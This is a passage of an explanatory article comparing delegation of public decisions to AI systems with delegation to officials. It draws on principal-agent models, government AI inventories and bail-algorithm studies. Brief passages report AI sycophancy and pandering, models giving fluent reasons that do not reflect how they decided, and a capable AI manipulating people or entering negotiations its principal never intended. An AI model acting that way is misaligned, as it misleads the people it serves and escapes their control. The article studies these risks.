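# Comparing delegation to AI systems with delegation to human officials and institutions

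## What is a decision right, and who can hold it?

Public authorities decide millions of individual cases when they grant or refuse benefits, set bail, award contracts and issue permits. For most of the twentieth century, an official decided each case within rules that a legislature had written. Since the 1960s, agencies have used software for a growing share of this work, and some of that software now runs on artificial intelligence (AI). Comparing delegation to AI systems with delegation to human officials and institutions means asking, for each kind of decision, whether the power to make it is safer with an AI system, with an official or public body, or with neither. Research on this question draws on the economics of delegation, public administration, and the record of software that governments already use.

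Suppose a student applies for a public grant, writing that her parents cannot pay for her studies. A caseworker could decide whether to accept her claim, as officials in the Netherlands once did. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how those decisions were made. Officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They gave a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could make her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that people with cars could pay for their own education.

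The agency could instead give its caseworkers binding written guidance, so that the decision depends less on who handles the file. Or it could write the rule into software that compares the parents' taxable income with a threshold. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls such programs hand-coded systems and gives the benefit-eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California as examples. A machine-learning model would use patterns in past cases to estimate whether these parents can pay, with no programmer setting the threshold. Experts can inspect some of these models, such as the regression formula that scores families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, but others are hard even for experts to inspect. A language-model agent, meaning a text-generating system that can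 also operate other software, could read the student's letter, query the tax office, ask her for a missing document and issue the decision. Estonia is rebuilding its public-service chatbot, Bürokratt, to work more like such an agent.

All five would be exercising a decision right: the recognised authority to settle a type of case or question with binding effect. Delegation is the grant of a decision right by one party to another, usually with conditions and a way to withdraw it. The party that grants the right is the principal, and the party that receives it is the delegate. Most parties in government are both. Citizens elect a legislature, which empowers a minister, who empowers an agency, whose head leaves the student's file to a caseworker. Discretion is the range of choices that the rules leave open to whoever decides. The Dutch official at his window had a great deal of it; a program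 with an income threshold has none. (Economists call the delegate an "agent", but AI engineers use that word for a kind of software.)

Whoever formally holds a decision right may not control the decision in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) cites the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. Bovens and Zouridis report that by the early 1980s a Dutch grants officer was still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice he pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Saying that an AI system "holds" a decision right therefore requires some care. The law usually leaves the right with an agency or an office-holder, even where statutes refer to a "computer program" that automates the decision, as IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency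 Test on Decision Systems* notes of Australia. A more useful test is whether the system's output takes effect unless a person steps in.

### The principal-agent problem

In every delegation, the delegate knows more than the principal and may want something else. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The caseworker has read the student's file and the minister has not. If the caseworker wants to finish his cases by Friday, he can refuse doubtful claims on weak grounds, and the minister will probably never find out. *Behavioural feasible set* cites the economist Wouter Dessein's condition that delegating a decision is efficient only when the delegate's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Formal models of delegation state this condition precisely.

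Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that automation does not remove the principal-agent problem, because the officials who deploy a system and the companies that build it are themselves delegates of the public, with interests of their own. They can justify keeping its workings secret by saying that claimants would game it or competitors would copy it, when the secrecy also hides bias or poor work. *New development* (2026) locates the problem in three relationships: between a user and an AI agent, between senior officials and juniors who work with AI agents, and between a government and the firm that develops the system. The system's own behaviour can also cause drift, a gap between the goal a principal set and the goal that the delegate's decisions serve. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an AI delegate may be reluctant to challenge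 or reject a request because of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with whoever is asking.

Principals have four usual controls: they select the delegate, prescribe procedures, monitor the work and impose sanctions. Dutch practice, as Bovens and Zouridis describe it, applied all four to junior officials. The law required careful preparation and proportionate decisions, and a superior had to sign them. Legal staff in municipal social services used to check welfare decisions before they went out, and claimants could object afterwards and then go to an administrative court without a lawyer. Officials also went through ordinary recruitment and could lose their posts.

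Selection also applies to software, and in one respect it is easier, because an agency can test a program on thousands of old files before using it on a live one, which no job interview allows. But the agency has to run the test. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners without enough testing on local law, and the chatbot wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

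Procedures carry over completely to hand-coded software, which cannot skip a step, but less surely to systems that learn. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws on administrative law to propose that AI systems that make governance decisions should give reasons, follow a set process and address public comments. The reasons are the weak point, because a language model can write a fluent justification that does not reflect the basis of its decision. Officials also rationalise, but a superior can at least question them about what they knew and when.

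Monitoring also applies to AI systems. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that agencies disclose a system's error profile, meaning how its error rates differ across groups, which an outsider can examine without seeing the code. Under their proposal, a lopsided profile should trigger a duty to disclose more. Checking finished decisions is too late for systems that act in many steps, so Rystrøm and colleagues call for oversight while the system runs.

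Sanctions, the fourth control, are the one that does not carry over to AI systems. An agency can withdraw or retrain a system, but this corrects a problem rather than imposing a penalty. The system has no salary or pension to lose, so this control exists only if the penalty falls on the supplier, the agency, or the official who relied on the output.

### Degrees of delegation

A government can give an AI system four degrees of authority over a decision. At the first, the system advises and an official decides. Canada's employment department, for example, uses a system that highlights essential details in the labour-market assessments behind applications to hire foreign workers, and an officer makes the decision. At the second, the system drafts a complete decision that an official must approve, as with the Dutch grants officer and his button. At the third, the decision takes effect automatically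 but can be appealed. From 1986 the Dutch computer decided grant applications and printed the result, and a person looked at the file only if the student lodged an objection. At the fourth, the decision is final. Clear examples are rare, but The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes an Australian MP, Kate Chaney, as saying that human decision-makers could not override the result of an automated tool for older people's care even when they thought it was wrong.

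The same scale fits people. A junior clerk advises or drafts, a caseworker decides subject to appeal, and a supreme court decides finally.

The lower degrees are hard to tell apart because the difference lies in what the human does. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, treats a decision as generally the official's own if he or she independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the product. An official who does none of this has approved a draft in form only. Even when a system only gives advice, its recommendations can nudge workers towards preferred pathways, especially when performance targets point the same way, as Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) observe in *Bureaucratic Silences*, an analysis of Canada's federal AI register.

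### Where discretion went

In 1980, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky published a theory of officials like the caseworker, whom he called street-level bureaucrats. These are public employees, such as welfare workers, police officers and tax inspectors, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. Legislators cannot foresee every case, so these workers constantly decide whether a rule applies and what it means. Lipsky wrote that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". On this view, the legislature never really kept the decision right over the student's grant.

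Bovens and Zouridis asked how computers affected these people. They distinguished three kinds of public agency, and Dutch student finance passed through all three.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
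| Discretion in carrying out the law | Ample | Little | None |
| Dutch student grants | Before automation in the mid-1960s | Formally from 1986 | Emerging after 1996 |

Speeding fines were also automated. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Afterwards, a camera recorded the licence plate and a central agency's computers sent out a fixed fine whatever the circumstances, even if a sign had been missing.

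The discretion moved to the people who design the system. They decide what "income" means in the code, how to treat a vague term and which databases to connect. Each choice then applies to every case, whereas a caseworker's misreading would affect only the cases that caseworker handles. The designers of the Dutch grant system coded their own interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected.

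Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to "decision-making factories" that process thousands of similar cases under laws mostly in if/then form. They left open whether the same would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. Machine learning and language models loosen that limit because they can handle cases for which nobody has written an if/then rule. They may also move discretion further from front-line officials. When an agency adapts a general-purpose model, an outside company has usually chosen the training data and design, and Rystrøm and colleagues point out that the agency can no longer fully inspect or control either.

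### Neither

There are more options than delegating to an official or a machine. A legislature could set the student's grant by statute. A jury of citizens could hear disputed claims, or a lottery could share out a limited number of grants among everyone who qualifies. A fixed rule could pay every student the same sum, so the clerk or computer making the payment would have nothing to judge. The law could also ban any authority from inquiring into a family's means. For some powers, a ban is better than any choice of delegate.

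### How much governments use AI

The fullest official count of government AI uses comes from the United States, where the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects a yearly inventory that excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses for 2025, up 69% in a year, and that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were pilots or at an earlier stage. Part of that increase reflects changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA alone went from 18 entries to 425, mostly because it changed what it reported.

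Few of these systems decide anything. The closest official marker is the label "high-impact", which applies to uses whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effect. It covers 445 uses, or 12.3%. Agencies placed another 110 in a category for uses presumed high-impact but judged not to be, often because the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is the principal basis. The number of assistants is certainly too low, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets an agency report routine drafting, summarising and scheduling once for the whole organisation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a rebuild of the official file, finds 56 uses in benefits processing. It also finds an established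 appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses, but agencies gave no answer for 317, and OMB requires one only for fully deployed systems.

Other countries' registers look similar. Canada's first federal register lists 409 systems at 42 bodies. Das and colleagues found that 86% of these support internal work and 39% are in production. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), which covers ordinary algorithms as well as AI, showed 1,450 entries on 5 June 2026, including 41 high-risk AI systems and 653 "impactful" algorithms.

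Inventories of AI can miss much of the software that makes decisions. The federal inventory excludes the eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California because they belong to the states. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* says that the agency, which pays the country's benefits, automates parts of its payments but does not use AI to process claims. On this evidence, most automated benefits decisions still follow hand-coded rules, while agencies use AI mostly to inform, draft and sort.

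Whether AI should go further depends on how it compares with officials on seven criteria, and officials have to meet the same ones.

- Accuracy is how often a decision-maker gets cases right, and whether it treats like cases alike.
- Error correlation is the tendency of decisions or decision-makers to be wrong in the same cases and in the same direction.
- Obedience is whether the delegate follows lawful instructions, and whether it refuses unlawful ones.
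- Corruptibility is how easily someone can turn particular decisions to private ends by bribery, threats or tampering.
- Capture is the lasting steering of a decision-maker towards an organised interest and away from the public purpose.
- Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences.
- Reversibility is how quickly and cheaply someone can undo a single decision, or the delegation itself.

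## When is it worth delegating a decision, and what should be compared?

A principal that delegates a decision usually gains information but gives up some control over the decision's aims. Economists weigh the gain against the loss with a short calculation that works for any delegate, whether an official or a program.

### The basic trade-off

Suppose an agency must decide how many hours of home care each disabled applicant should get per week, and that there is a correct number for each applicant. Suppose too that harm grows with the square of the error, so an award that is off by four hours does four times as much harm as one that is off by two. This assumption, called squared loss, keeps the algebra simple, but it treats an hour too many as being as bad as an hour too few, which few applicants would accept.

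The minister knows only the applicants' average need and the variance, which is the mean squared distance of their needs from that average. If she decides without learning more, her best choice is to give everyone the average, and her expected loss equals the variance.

A delegate who has studied the file can err in two ways. Bias is a constant error in one direction, such as that of an official who trims every award to protect the budget, or of a program whose designers set a threshold too low. (It need not involve prejudice.) Noise is error that varies from case to case and averages out to zero. If the right award is x, the delegate gives x + b + e, where b is the bias and e the noise. The squared error is b² + 2be + e². Because e averages zero whatever the bias, the middle term drops out on average and leaves the squared bias plus the variance of the noise. Delegation therefore beats an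 uninformed decision when

b² + variance of the noise < variance of the unknown facts.

Some invented figures show how this works.

| Decision-maker | Squared bias | Variance of the bias | Variance of the noise | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed minister | – | – | – | 16 |
| Official, bias of 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| AI system, bias of 3 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| AI system, bias of about 3 | 9 | 4 | 0.5 | 13.5 |

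Both delegates beat the minister. The AI system in the third row also beats the official, despite its larger bias, because it is far less noisy. (How accurate real officials and systems are is a matter for measurement.)

That ranking depends on knowing the bias. The classic models of Aghion and Tirole and of Dessein assume that the principal knows it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls that assumption unrealistic for AI systems. In the last row, the agency's best estimate of the bias is still 3, but the true figure could be higher or lower, with a variance of 4. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, so the expected squared bias is 9 + 4 = 13 and the loss rises to 13.5. The official is now the better choice, although the AI system itself hasn't changed. In this example, any variance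 above 0.5 reverses the ranking, and above 6.5 the minister would do better to give everyone the average.

The same correction applies to officials. An agency that has never measured its caseworkers' bias should also add a variance to their score, and may find it knows less about them than it thought.

The calculation also gives the value of testing. Suppose the AI system's bias follows a normal distribution and a trial would reveal it before the agency chooses. The agency would then use the system if the bias were smaller than about 3.1 in either direction, and otherwise keep the official. Its expected loss would fall to about 7, which is lower than if it chose either delegate without a trial.

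The model leaves out a lot. It adds up losses case by case, so a faulty threshold that deprives a thousand applicants of two hours each counts the same as a thousand two-hour errors made by different officials in different directions. It treats bias and noise as fixed, although bribery or hacking can change them after the delegation. It also describes a single, irreversible choice, whereas an uncertain bias is much less of a risk if the principal can dismiss the delegate after a bad month.

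### Politicians, bureaucrats and judges

Economists have used richer models to study which tasks should go to which human delegate. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) compares an elected politician with a senior bureaucrat, such as a central banker. In the model, the outcome depends on ability and effort, and the public sees only the outcome. The politician needs a result good enough for re-election and gains nothing by exceeding it, while the bureaucrat wants to look as able as possible to peers and future employers.

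If people differ widely in their ability to do the task, a good outcome reveals more about the person, so the bureaucrat works harder. The politician works less, because re-election depends more on happening to have the talent. Alesina and Tabellini therefore give technical tasks, such as monetary policy, regulation and public debt management, to bureaucrats, and leave politicians the tasks in which effort matters more than ability. The working-paper version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* also gives politicians tasks that require compensating the losers or that need flexibility because the public's wishes may change. It recommends bureaucrats where small but powerful interests have a lot at stake.

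It is harder to say whether politicians or bureaucrats should handle redistribution. With three voters, a politician can win by splitting the money between two of them, and can then put in less effort. Voters who do not know which group they will be in prefer a bureaucrat if someone can instruct him to divide the money fairly and trust him to do it. If his division would be arbitrary, cautious voters may prefer the politician, who must at least include a majority. Alesina and Tabellini cite a study by Stuti Khemani of two Indian commissions that divide money among the states. It found that the non-political commission followed equity goals more closely than the one that included politicians.

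*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) compares politicians with "judges", its word for any officials who do not face re-election. An official makes two decisions, and a politician faces an election between them. The official knows which option is best for the public but may not share the public's aims. Suppose that voters would pick the right option 60% of the time, and that 70% of officials share their aims. Deciding both questions by referendum would yield 1.2 right decisions on average, and leaving both to a judge would yield 1.4. A politician who cares mostly about keeping the job panders by taking the popular option first, then follows her own views once she is re-elected. She gets 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 decisions right on average. As long as voters cannot tell before the election whether her first decision was right, she is never the best choice of the three.

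A politician who cares more about the decision than about the job acts on her own views from the start. Voters can then remove officials whose choices suggest different aims, which raises the average to about 1.44, slightly above the judge's. Fast feedback does not affect this politician's choices, but it can affect those of a politician who cares mostly about the job. If voters are likely enough to learn before the election whether her first decision was right, she will make the right one even if she does not share their aims, and her average rises from 1.3 to 1.7.

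Judges are therefore preferable when the public knows little about the issue, when the facts are hard to find out, and when feedback is slow. They are also preferable when a majority is likely to seriously harm a minority. But Maskin and Tirole would give judges less discretion than politicians, because politicians' choices help voters decide whom to remove. They would leave the most important decisions to people who face election.

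### A delegate without a career

Both models' conclusions depend on what officials want for themselves. An AI system does not apply for its next job or stand for re-election, so neither set of conclusions can be assumed to hold for it.

Alesina and Tabellini's argument about technical tasks mostly does not apply to a program. It depends on officials choosing to work less hard when the outcome will reveal little about their talent, which a program does not do. The incentive that matters is now the supplier's, which wants the next contract. If the agency can recognise quality and pays for it, the supplier is in the bureaucrat's position. If the agency only checks that a product meets the minimum in the tender, the supplier is in the politician's position and has no reason to exceed it.

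Alesina and Tabellini also note that if society could write enforceable contracts that paid for results, bureaucrats would always do better than politicians. They set this case aside because public policy has many goals that are hard to measure. Training an AI system on a stated objective is close to writing such a contract and has the same problem, since the system will pursue whatever the agency managed to measure. The argument about redistribution applies better to AI. Software can apply a published formula to every claimant without needing anyone's vote. Alesina and Tabellini point out that politicians want to keep control of redistribution because handing out money wins elections. Politicians would still want that control if software applied the formula, and they could keep it by writing the formula themselves.

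Maskin and Tirole's case for judges applies better to AI systems. In their model, a judge is valuable because her aims may match the public's, and one can ask whether a program's aims do too. But their judge studies hard cases because she wants to leave a legacy, whereas a program consults only the sources its builders connected. A language model can also pander without seeking re-election, through the sycophancy that *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns of.

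Maskin and Tirole show that a cautious public does better with two judges serving one term each than with one judge serving two, because two draws from the pool of candidates are less risky than one. An agency that uses the same model for every case makes only one draw, so it takes the greater risk. The agency also learns least about the model's bias when feedback is slow, which is when the argument for using judges is strongest. Slow feedback also makes it hard to learn about a new judge's bias, but she hears far fewer cases than the model decides.

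### Human and digital algorithms

Agencies choose between AI systems and fallible human officials. Coglianese and Lai (2022) build their argument in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* on this point. They describe human decision-making as algorithms too, in the brain and in the procedures of legislatures, courts and agencies. Fatigue, poor memory, prejudice and groupthink impair these human algorithms, and outsiders often cannot tell how they reached a result. Coglianese and Lai ask which kind of algorithm, digital or human, works better for a given task. A shorter version of the argument, The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, adds slowness to the list of human failings. In early 2022 the US tax authority estimated that it might still have 35 million returns from the previous year to process, and planned to hire up to 10,000 people to work through the paper. Przegalinska, in *Rationality,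 Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, likewise objects that a critic of AI in organisations had compared it with an idealised picture of human judgement.

The case for automation covers only some decisions. Coglianese sets three preconditions for automation in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for the US body that advises federal agencies on procedure.

- **A precise goal.** Someone must be able to state the objective mathematically. "Make the fewest errors about eligibility" qualifies. "Make few errors and be fair to minorities" may not, because the agency must first define fairness and then say how much accuracy it would give up for it, and statutes seldom tell it.
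- **Enough data on repeated cases.** X-rays of miners' lungs are plentiful and alike. Asylum claims turn on a "well-founded fear" of persecution, and the circumstances may be unique to each applicant.
- **Data that still fit the world.** A model trained on ordinary years may forecast badly in a recession caused by a pandemic. Coglianese adds that human forecasters struggle then too.

Human rule-makers also get goals wrong. For years, American regulators judged medicine packaging by how well it kept children out. Many adults also struggled to open the containers and then left them open, so the regulators had to redefine the goal.

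A system that meets the preconditions must still improve on the status quo. Coglianese suggests that officials compare the two on the agency's own goals, the treatment of the people directly affected and the effects on everyone else. He recommends giving each a rough plus or minus rather than calculating a single total, because a gain in speed and a loss in racial equity have no common unit. How much error is acceptable also depends on the stakes. A postal service might accept a few more missorted letters to save a lot of money, but a safety inspector of offshore oil rigs should not accept more mistakes for that reason. He also recommends testing a system on past data, perhaps running it alongside officials for a time, and evaluating it again soon after the switch, while the agency still has staff who know how to do the work.

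Coglianese wrote these preconditions for models trained on one task. A language model can decide an asylum claim without a set of similar claims to learn from, and it can work from a goal as vague as "reasonable", so the preconditions now matter mainly for testing. An agency that cannot say what a good decision is, or has no reliable examples of one, can still run the model, but it cannot find out how biased the model is. The last row of the table in the squared-loss example describes this situation.

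### Objections to the comparison

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the idea that officials and machines do the same job with different error rates. They call the comparison one of "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones". They argue that whether a defendant committed a crime has a right answer, but how long the sentence should be depends on what punishment is for. If so, sentencing has no correct answer to serve as x in the squared-loss model. They also argue that machines favour whatever is easy to count and struggle to make exceptions. Their point about right answers still holds, but their claim about exceptions is less convincing now that a language model can read an unusual college application and give a sensible reason for bending the rule.

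Coglianese concedes much of this, because his first precondition rules out tasks whose goal nobody can state precisely. He also observes that vague agreement among officials can hide trade-offs that an algorithm would force them to settle openly. But settling them openly is not always an improvement. Judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment will sentence differently, whereas a model would settle the disagreement once for everybody. Solove and Matsumi see some value in the judges' inconsistency, because it may reflect society's own ambivalence.

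Another objection concerns how a decision-maker reaches a result. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh holds that "what matters is the result, not the process". He would accept an AI judge whose opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges, even if its workings involved no legal rules. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, replies that people reasonably care about process too. For example, most of us would want to choose our own spouse even if a government data analyst would choose better. He argues that the rule of law exists mainly to respect people's capacity to weigh reasons and act on them, and asks whether a decision-maker without that capacity can fully respect it in others.

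Tasioulas accepts that this consideration may not settle whether to automate a given decision, and its weight varies by context. Few applicants for a parking permit care whether anyone understood the rules, but a defendant facing prison probably does. Some lawyers go further and assert a right to a human decision, which *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) traces to European data-protection law. However, human involvement does not guarantee respect. The Dutch grants officer who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal could have weighed the reasons but did not.

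The objection from legitimacy is the hardest to answer. In 2016, to save money, the human services department of Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments of how much home care disabled residents needed with an algorithm built by a software company. The change led to a case in federal court. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, use the case to argue that agencies that automate in this way undermine their own authority. Legislatures give agencies broad powers because agencies have expertise and can adapt to circumstances. An agency that replaces its experts with a purchased formula removes the reason for giving it those powers. Comparing error rates would miss this objection, because the comparison assumes that the agency may delegate the decision.

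Coglianese's framework includes law and public opinion, and Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, advise agencies to plan for controversy. But the framework treats both mainly as risks to the agency, which could lose a lawsuit or anger the public. An agency could win every lawsuit over a system that still exercises a power no legislature meant to hand over. Coglianese and Lai are right, though, that existing procedures are often opaque and unaccountable too, and a nurse's unexplained assessment is not legitimate just because a nurse made it. Calo and Citron would also let agencies adopt tools that strengthen their expertise. It is sensible to ask separately, of the nurse and of the algorithm, who authorised each to decide and on what grounds.

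### New problems for a more capable delegate

Herrmann and colleagues drop the assumption, made so far in this comparison, that the set of cases is fixed. They judge a delegate by its accuracy, its alignment (how closely its aims match the principal's) and its reach (the problems it can take on and the options it has in each).

Herrmann and colleagues first ask when a principal should be willing to delegate every kind of problem. Even if the two share the same aims, the principal must trust the delegate totally, meaning that if she learns it expects an option to be worth at least a certain amount, she must expect the same. If their aims may differ, the condition is stricter, and she must agree with the delegate about which of any two options is better once she knows what it believes and wants. Delegating only one kind of problem requires far less, because greater accuracy can make up for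 a moderate difference in aims, as it did for the AI system with the known bias. This is a good reason to grant decision rights one type of case at a time. The proofs assume delegates that consistently maximise expected utility, which neural networks may not do, but Herrmann and colleagues argue that less orderly systems only make the problem harder.

Whether to delegate also depends on the choices available to each party. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open or leave each of three boxes with uncertain payoffs. Bob can do the same with those three and two more, which contain only gains. They have identical beliefs, aims and decision rules, yet Alice averages about 0.67 per box and Bob 1.9. She should delegate to him only because he faces better choices. If the extra boxes had offered him much worse options, the advice could have been the opposite. Herrmann and colleagues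 suggest that a capable AI system might have sophisticated ways of manipulating people that humans lack, or end up in high-stakes automated negotiations that its principal would never have entered.

Something similar could happen in a benefits office. A caseworker reviews a claim once a year, but a system that can review every claim every night must decide what to do about a single week of overtime. That question hardly arose before. Suppose the AI system with a loss of 9.5 on old files goes live, and one case in five is now of a new kind on which its bias is 8. Its loss on those cases is 64.5, so its overall loss is 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 64.5 = 20.5. The test on old files was accurate, but it covered only the kinds of problems that existed before the delegation.

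Coglianese's third precondition deals with a world that changes by itself, whereas here the delegation causes the change. Running the system alongside officials would reveal some of the new cases, but not those that appear only once its decisions take effect and claimants respond to them. Officials can face the same difficulty. An excellent record as a clerk does not prove that someone will run a department well, and an agency with new powers meets new problems. The shift is usually slower with officials, though, because an agency must hire and train people before it can take on more.

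Herrmann and colleagues propose that a principal who faces repeated decisions learn whether to delegate by delegating some cases, keeping others, and comparing the results. This method settles on the better choice in their preliminary simulations, but they warn that it becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A city could use it to learn whether to let a system issue parking permits, but a child-protection agency would have to experiment with decisions about removing children from their parents.

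## Who decides more accurately and consistently?

The outcome of an asylum claim in the United States depends a great deal on which judge hears it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judging, cites *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) among the studies that found extreme differences between judges even though cases were assigned at random. With random assignment, every judge should receive about the same mix of strong and weak claims over time, so large differences in their decisions must come from the judges.

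Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail cases in which 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, decided whether a defendant could go home on a promise to return or had to put up money first. Rulings on similar cases matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time, which is close to guessing, when two different magistrates did. Based on models of how each magistrate ruled, two of them would disagree in 94% of cases in which the defendant was 24 or younger.

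If a case has one right answer and two magistrates disagree about it, one of them is wrong. Disagreement in 45% of cases would therefore mean that magistrates err at least 22.5% of the time on average. The true minimum is probably lower, because cases that look similar in court data may differ in other ways. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records for a sample of rulings that their models could not explain, and every one involved a mistake on a form, a charge from outside the county, or a detail missing from the data. The gap between 76% and 55% better indicates how much a ruling depends on the magistrate.

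### Scatter and tilt

The squared-loss example described the bias and noise of a single delegate. An agency with many officials has another source of noise because officials differ from one another. Suppose an applicant should get 20 hours of home care, and four caseworkers would award 14, 18, 20 and 24. Their average is 19, so their common bias is one hour, which adds 1 to the loss. The variance of their awards around 19 adds 13, so differences between the caseworkers account for almost all of the total loss of 14.

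A program that always awarded this applicant 17 hours would have a loss of only 9. It would also treat like applicants alike, but it would give all of them too few hours. (The consequences of so many decisions sharing an error are a separate criterion.) Consistency is easy to achieve in software and proves little by itself, since a program that refuses every claim is perfectly consistent.

Officials have common biases too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which professional judges anchored on irrelevant numbers or let hindsight affect their view of what someone should have foreseen. Judges also seem to commit the gambler's fallacy sometimes, treating a run of similar rulings as a reason to expect a different one next. Judges often claim to weigh many factors, but in one bail experiment a rule with only two factors best described how 75.5% of participants decided.

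### Why researchers study bail

To compare the accuracy of human and AI decisions, researchers need an outcome to check them against, and bail cases provide one. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant may go home until trial. In many places, the judge may legally consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, and the court later learns whether a released defendant did either.

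An algorithm's predictions can be checked only for defendants whom judges release, because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done at home. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Suppose that 100 defendants look identical on paper and a judge releases 60, of whom 12, or 20%, miss court or get arrested again. An algorithm that reads only the paperwork would treat all 100 alike, and its designers might assume that the 40 in jail would also have had a 20% failure rate. But the judge met the defendants and may have noticed things that the paperwork leaves out. If she jailed the ones who seemed to be planning to leave the state, their true rate might be 50%, and an algorithm that released them would do far worse than its designers expected. The algorithm might do as well as they hoped if she had relied on something irrelevant, such as slouching.

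Judges may also have aims that the researchers do not measure. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant to punish him has not mispredicted the defendant's risk. Bail law reduces this problem by ruling out most other aims, but it cannot stop judges from having them.

### Judges against algorithms

In the best-known comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City. Cases went at random to judges who differed in leniency, so the lenient judges' cases showed how some of the defendants whom strict judges would jail behave when released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved if released.

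Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a simulation in which the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" mainly meant failing to appear in court. The judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges outperformed them, presumably because it applied their general policy more consistently.

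Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted. He estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in prediction. Using an algorithm where those mistakes occurred was clearly better than leaving the decisions to judges. Whether to use it for every decision depended on how one weighed jailing against crime.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges already saw a risk score and often overrode it. Their method also relies on random assignment. For example, among defendants whose score falls below some cutoff, judges who release 80% might see misconduct in 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% might see it in 11%. Extending the line suggests that a judge who released the whole group would see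 about 12%, as would an algorithm that released everyone below the cutoff. Angelova and colleagues repeated the estimate for many cutoffs and compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

At the same release rate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better to choose their exceptions by flipping a coin. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%.

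The better judges had similar politics and experience to the rest and overrode the score about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The study is good evidence that most of these judges added noise to a score they had already seen, but it did not test how they would have decided without one.

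### Two randomised trials

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave the opposite result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that scores defendants on their age and roughly eight facts about their criminal history. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation.

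Randomisation avoids much of the selective-labels problem. Some defendants would cause no trouble if released without cash bail, and random assignment should put about the same share of these harmless defendants in each half of the trial. If judges with the score release 58 harmless people per hundred defendants without cash bail, and judges without the score release 55, then judges with the score must have imposed cash bail on about three fewer harmless people per hundred. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing who those people were or how many defendants were harmless in total.

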